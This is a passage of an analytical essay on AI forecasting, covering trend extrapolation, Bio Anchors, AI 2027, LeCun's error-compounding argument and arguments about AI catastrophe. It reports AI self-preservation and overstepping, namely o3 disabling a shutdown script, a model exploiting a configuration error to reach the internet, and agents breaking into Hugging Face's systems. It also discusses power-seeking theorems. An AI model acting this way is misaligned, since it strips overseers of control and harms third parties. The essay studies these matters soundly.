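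Experts expected even slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, when the best 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR announced a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The median expert gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds by 2028. With either the 196-day or the 89-day doubling time, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight hours before the end of 2027.

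None of this says how far ahead a trend remains useful. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied that question with the cost histories of 53 technologies in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treated the logarithm of each cost as a steady trend plus random yearly shocks that never wear off. If the shocks have standard deviation σ and a forecaster estimates the trend from m years of data, her typical error after T years is

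σ × √(T + T²/m).

The first term comes from new shocks, and the second from not knowing the true trend. They made forecasts from earlier parts of each record, and the errors grew roughly as the formula predicts once they allowed for correlation between one year's shocks and the next's.

Suppose the 80 percent horizon starts at 3.1 hours and doubles every four months, yearly shocks have a standard deviation of one doubling (an invented figure), and there are six years of data.

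| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 hours | 6 to 108 hours |
| 2 | 198 hours | 22 to 1,800 hours |
| 4 | 12,700 hours | 380 to 424,000 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the last range runs from about ten weeks to two centuries of work. Because the record is so short, uncertainty about the trend itself accounts for 40 percent of the squared error by the fourth year. Even this range assumes that nothing, such as a chip shortage or an agreement to slow down, breaks the trend.

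### Forecasts built from an account of causes

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast AI progress from the inputs that produce it. She estimated how much computation would be enough to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy, using biological comparisons that ranged from one human childhood (about 10²⁴ operations) to the whole of evolution (about 10⁴¹). She then estimated how fast chips would get cheaper, how fast budgets would grow and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Her median date was 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later.

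*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026), a reading of an essay by Alexander, credits Cotra's Bio Anchors report with foreseeing that larger models would keep improving and that an AI boom would follow. But Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that, for language models, it halved about every eight months.

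Changing a single parameter, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, can move the forecast date by years. Suppose the computation needed is a million times what anyone can afford, and the amount people can afford doubles every year. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, the computation becomes affordable in about 14 years. If they halve it every eight months, it becomes affordable in about eight years.

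Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether this explains the error. One suspected that Cotra would have adjusted other parameters if the answer had come out too early to sound reasonable, and noted that her 2022 update made about five changes, all of which moved the forecast date earlier. Another replied that she had used the only study of algorithmic progress then available. Nobody can settle this from the report alone, but when many of a model's inputs are uncertain, a forecaster can reach almost any date with defensible choices. The mechanism therefore constrains the forecast less than it appears to.

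*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, described month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and speed it up. In its scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the authors' latest grading of their own forecast, puts progress so far at about 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed. If that ratio held, the March 2027 milestone would arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028. It may not hold, because the scenario's later steps depend on AI accelerating its own development, and events so far have tested that assumption only a little.

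Their current model combines three estimates of when AI will automate programming, one of which relies on METR's time horizons. They find it hard to say what time horizon would amount to full automation. They are less uncertain about the equivalent threshold for coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. So a forecast based on causes still depends on a trend for each cause and on a threshold that nobody has observed.

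In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) suggests that trends usually work better for forecasting progress on tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it cannot do at all, there is no trend to extend, so he prefers to reason from how much computation and data the human brain uses. He points to a 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng, which listed none of the skills that mattered most by 2025, such as programming and mathematics.

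Erdil applies his method to human-level AI. He assumes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's will take between the computation people have already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit for what evolution could have used. He spreads the probability evenly over those 15 powers of ten. If cumulative computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of them, which gives a 20 percent chance of finding the algorithms by then. He halves this to 10 percent because the model may be wrong.

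Erdil's criticism of extrapolation is convincing, but the alternative has little track record. The 20 percent figure comes from spreading the probability evenly, which nothing known about brains or networks requires. Cotra reasoned in much the same way and probably forecast too late a date. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom Erdil also cites, used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI in 2029, and that date has not arrived.

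### Unresolved questions and shared opinions

The forecasts people care about most are for dates still years away, and accuracy on questions that resolve soon has not shown whose long-range forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. Sempere gives one reason in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. If a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, a forecaster who says "zero" will have a better record than one who says 2 percent until it happens. There is an 82 percent chance that it won't happen within ten years.

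People may disagree about whether a forecast came true even after its date has passed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 percent of the 103 AI researchers surveyed by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. A few months earlier, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had expected it in 2050, if it came this century. The panel used a much stricter definition, which required AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

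The forecasters are also less independent of one another than they may seem. Cotra came third in the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, and the group behind *AI 2027* helped write the analysis. Alexander graded the AI Impacts surveys and Cotra's report, and co-wrote *AI 2027*. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, prominent forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. They may not have copied one another, but they were all seeing the same news, so their errors are likely to be correlated. If the errors of 100 forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasters.

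## Whether knowledge of neural networks supports forecasts of long-run outcomes

When someone who builds neural networks says what AI will do to society over the coming decades, many people give the forecast extra weight because of the speaker's technical knowledge. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI researchers know how neural networks work.
2. This knowledge tells them what later AI systems will do.
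3. What those systems do determines what happens to society.
4. Researchers' forecasts of what happens to society are therefore justified.

### From networks to society

The first premise is true of how developers build and train a network, but much less true of how a trained network produces its answers. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of seeing how AI models reason. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm later admitted that the claim was false.

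The second premise concerns systems that nobody has built. A researcher who knows the rules and parameters of today's networks does not know which training methods developers will use in ten years. In 2019 she could have known everything about models trained only to predict text without foreseeing that developers would add reinforcement learning. Unless she works for a leading developer, she also can't examine its unreleased models, so she may not know the present state of the field. A modest error about the rate of progress also leads to a very large error in her forecast within a few years.

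The third premise considers only the machines, but long-run outcomes also depend on what people do. Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong partly because it overlooked this. Investors decide how much computing power developers can buy, and governments decide what developers may do with it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that figures on deaths caused by today's AI would be little help in predicting future technology or how society will react to it.

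Researchers also use their knowledge inconsistently. In the AI Impacts surveys, they gave conflicting answers about tasks and occupations. AI experts had some advantage over superforecasters on AI progress in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but those questions were about test scores a few years ahead, so the result provides little evidence about the third premise.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

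In the second half of 2026, AI developers repeatedly slowed their own work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower development, although Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, notes that other forces still pushed for acceleration. Later that month, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

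On 30 November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic delayed the training because of a forecast of what later models would do, unlike OpenAI's pauses, which were responses to what its models had already done.

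So far the effect on the pace of progress has probably been small. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, and a pause simply shifts this trend by its own length, an 11-day pause leaves models about 6 percent behind where they would have been, and a six-week delay about 21 percent. Both gaps are much smaller than the uncertainty in a one-year forecast. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, which will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, so it had plenty of money for further development.

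Amodei also announced a rule that could matter more if other companies adopted it. Whenever Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. This would slow the trend for as long as the rule lasts, whereas a single pause would delay it only once. Suppose each new model takes 120 days to develop and doubles the length of task that AI can complete. Adding 14 days to every cycle would reduce the growth in task length over two years from about 68-fold to about 44-fold.

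OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it suggested using perplexity, together with other evaluations, to set the thresholds at which developers must show that their safeguards are adequate. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4. It has fallen predictably as developers have scaled up their models. But using it to set thresholds could make it a poorer guide to what models can do, an example of Goodhart's law. If a lower perplexity brings extra obligations, developers will have a reason to improve their models in ways that leave it unchanged, such as more reinforcement learning.

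Responses like these also make warnings about AI hard to score. If developers take precautions because of a warning and no disaster follows, the warning may have been wrong, or the precautions may have prevented the disaster.

### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has argued from the way language models write that they are "doomed". A model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The first token is then safe with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)², and all n with probability

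P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1 percent chance of error on each token, the chance that its whole answer is correct falls below one half after 69 tokens. If the chance of error is 0.1 percent, this takes 693 tokens. To have an even chance of getting a 100,000-token answer right, the model could make only about one error per 144,000 tokens.

LeCun stated his main assumption, "assuming independence of errors", on the slide that gave the formula (quoted in PPC Land). *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists two further assumptions, that e is the same for every token and that a model can never recover from an error.

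Independence turns out to matter less than recovery. Let eₜ be the chance of a first error at token t. The chance of no error at all is then

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ),

whether or not errors are independent. This shrinks exponentially if eₜ stays above some fixed value. But an answer can contain an error and still end up right, because the model can notice the mistake and correct it.

Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each token, and that a model on the wrong track returns with probability c. The chance that it is on the right track after n tokens is

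c/(c + e) + e/(c + e) × (1 − c − e)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks toward zero, so the chance approaches c/(c + e) rather than zero. The table uses an e of 1 percent and an invented c of 10 percent.

| Tokens | Correct if errors are permanent | On the right track if the model can recover |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% |

Miranda proposes testing which of these curves real systems follow, but reports no results. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning, still treats early errors as the main structural weakness of these models, because a model cannot change a token after generating it. But a model can write that an earlier step was wrong and redo it.

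Dropping the independence assumption does not always help. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which earlier errors make later ones more likely, so that the chance of failure at step t is roughly

q × (1 + k)^(t − 1).

Here q is the chance of failure at the first step and k is the strength of the effect. If q is 0.1 percent and k is 0.01, the chance of failure reaches about 2 percent by step 300. Nobody has fitted these numbers to a real model.

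*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only a few tokens matter, such as factual claims and logical steps. It cites a measurement that about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. But if 9 percent of tokens are critical and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct 40 percent of the time and a 10,000-token answer about 0.01 percent of the time. Accuracy still decays exponentially, only more slowly. To avoid exponential decay, the number of critical tokens must grow more slowly than the text, which the paper assumes but does not measure directly.

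LeCun's argument has a larger gap as a forecast because it doesn't estimate how fast the error rate, e, will fall. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* notes that, by his own formula, halving e doubles the length of text a model can write coherently, so the formula limits a model with a given e but not its successors. Models now complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours.

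Models also work with tools that catch mistakes. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The first version of the proof had 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If a model could not correct its errors, it would have to make fewer than one per 25 million lines to have an even chance of completing a proof that long. With a checker, it can be less accurate because it can rewrite whatever the checker rejects.

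*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. LeCun also has objections that don't depend on the formula. One, described by The Decoder, is that language models lack a fundamental understanding of physical reality. Proofs written in Lean do not test for that understanding.

### Foreseeing the endpoint without the path

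Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to become so capable that it kills everyone. They defend this forecast by arguing that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. For example, we can predict that Stockfish, a leading chess program, will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. They don't base the forecast on detailed knowledge of neural networks, and they guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as far along as it would need to be to solve the big problems in AI.

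This would be a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense, and in chess it is an excellent one. If a player's rating is d points above her opponent's, her expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. An advantage of 800 points gives an expected score of 0.99. But the ratings come from thousands of games under fixed rules, and Stockfish's programmers built it to win. It also starts with the same pieces as its opponent. A strong amateur can beat a chess program that starts without its queen and rooks. The analogy therefore supports a forecast about AI only if AI has a goal that conflicts with ours and enough resources to pursue it.

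The usual argument for such a conflict concerns instrumental goals, which help to achieve other goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them if nobody turns it off and it has more computers.

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, an AI can accept being shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten states, there is a one in ten chance that shutdown is best. With 99 other states, the chance is one in 100. Their theorems show that, in a wide class of environments where staying on keeps more options open, most ways of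 assigning value to the outcomes favour staying on.

The result depends on how an AI gets its goals. Suppose training has a 90 percent chance of producing an AI that prefers to shut down when asked, and otherwise gives it a random goal. In the ten-state example, there is then a 91 percent chance that shutdown is the AI's best option. Turner's theorems show what to expect from an ideal planner if we know nothing about how training shapes its goals, so they cannot show that training will fail.

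Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a related objection in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). Most functions that fit a network's training data would give useless answers on new data, so if we only counted functions, we would expect networks to fail there. They usually succeed, because training strongly favours some functions over others. Counting alone is therefore unreliable, but this doesn't show that training favours the goals developers want, and in emergent misalignment training did not favour them.

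Under other assumptions, the mathematics implies that a machine would do better to obey. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a machine that wants to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine lets her decide, she allows the action only when it is good, which is worth 6 on average. The machine therefore has a reason to leave her in control, as long as she judges well and it really wants to do what she wants.

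Current systems give evidence for both views. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task, but Palisade later reported that some models still resisted under clearer instructions. The case of the OpenAI model that gained internet access in September fits Omohundro's argument fairly well, since internet access is useful for many tasks. OpenAI contained that incident, but this does not show whether it could contain a far more capable system.

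Amodei has objected that the pessimists' argument assumes an AI with a single narrow goal, while real models have more complicated characters. Critics reply that pessimists argue for this single-mindedness rather than assuming it. The dispute is about how the goals of much more capable systems will develop, so knowledge of present networks cannot settle it.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining the frequency of small impacts with physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI.

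In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones. The first was that developers could build such AI by 2070, the second that they would have strong incentives to, and the last that the result would be an existential catastrophe. He gave the six premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 5 percent. Raising each by ten percentage points, capped at 100 percent, gives nearly 13 percent, and lowering each by ten gives less than 2 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

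Other people's estimates vary even more. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records cannot show whom to believe. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from zero to one, showing reliably which forecaster is better with Brier scores would take about a trillion forecasts. This example overstates the problem, because a test using only rare events would take far fewer. The second forecaster might give 1 percent to 500 different events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. If 1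 percent were right, the chance that none would happen is only 0.7 percent, so people could soon tell that she was exaggerating. The harder problem is that someone who is good at forecasting other rare events may not be good at forecasting this one.

They conclude that governments should not use these estimates as grounds for restricting AI development, and add that restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful either. Readers of *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning* similarly argued that doubts about experts justify a wider range of dates rather than later dates.

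The reply is right about the probabilities, because an argument that an estimate of 10 percent has no sound basis applies just as well to an estimate of 0.01 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates. That may be a good rule for governments, but a rule about who has to provide evidence doesn't show that the risk is small.

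Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out a different problem with giving a single probability of catastrophe. Scientists can calculate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, then work out how much an attempt would help. AI risk has no such baseline, because people create it, and making a system do what its users want is part of making a good product. A probability of catastrophe from AI therefore combines the danger of the technology with a guess about how people will respond, and a government can't use it to work out how much any particular law would change the risk. Lohn urges policymakers to use other ways of handling uncertainty besides asking experts for a probability.

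### Possibilities, conditions and dates

People on both sides sometimes defend one kind of claim with evidence for another. LeCun claimed that language models could not produce long, reliable answers, and that claim fails as soon as one does. The pessimists have good evidence that AI systems can act against their developers' intentions, because it has happened. They have much less evidence that such a system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. But their opponents haven't shown that this is impossible, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to have.

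Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is that if anyone builds an AI far more capable than people, using anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. The chess analogy supports the narrower claim that an AI with overwhelming advantages and a conflicting goal would probably get its way. To support the broader claim, they also need to show that present methods would almost certainly produce such a goal. Turner's theorems and the experiments on shutdown show that this is a serious possibility, but they fall well short of showing that it is almost certain.

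Amodei's more hopeful claim is conditional too. Lotz quotes him as saying of AI's risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He may be right, but nobody has tested which choices would be enough for systems much more capable than today's.

LeCun's formula and Turner's theorems don't include a rate of progress, so they can't be used to predict a date. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think the timing is hard to predict. People who give dates mostly extend trends in test results or computing power. To forecast a catastrophe by a particular year, they would also have to estimate whether developers will keep using present methods and whether governments will allow it.
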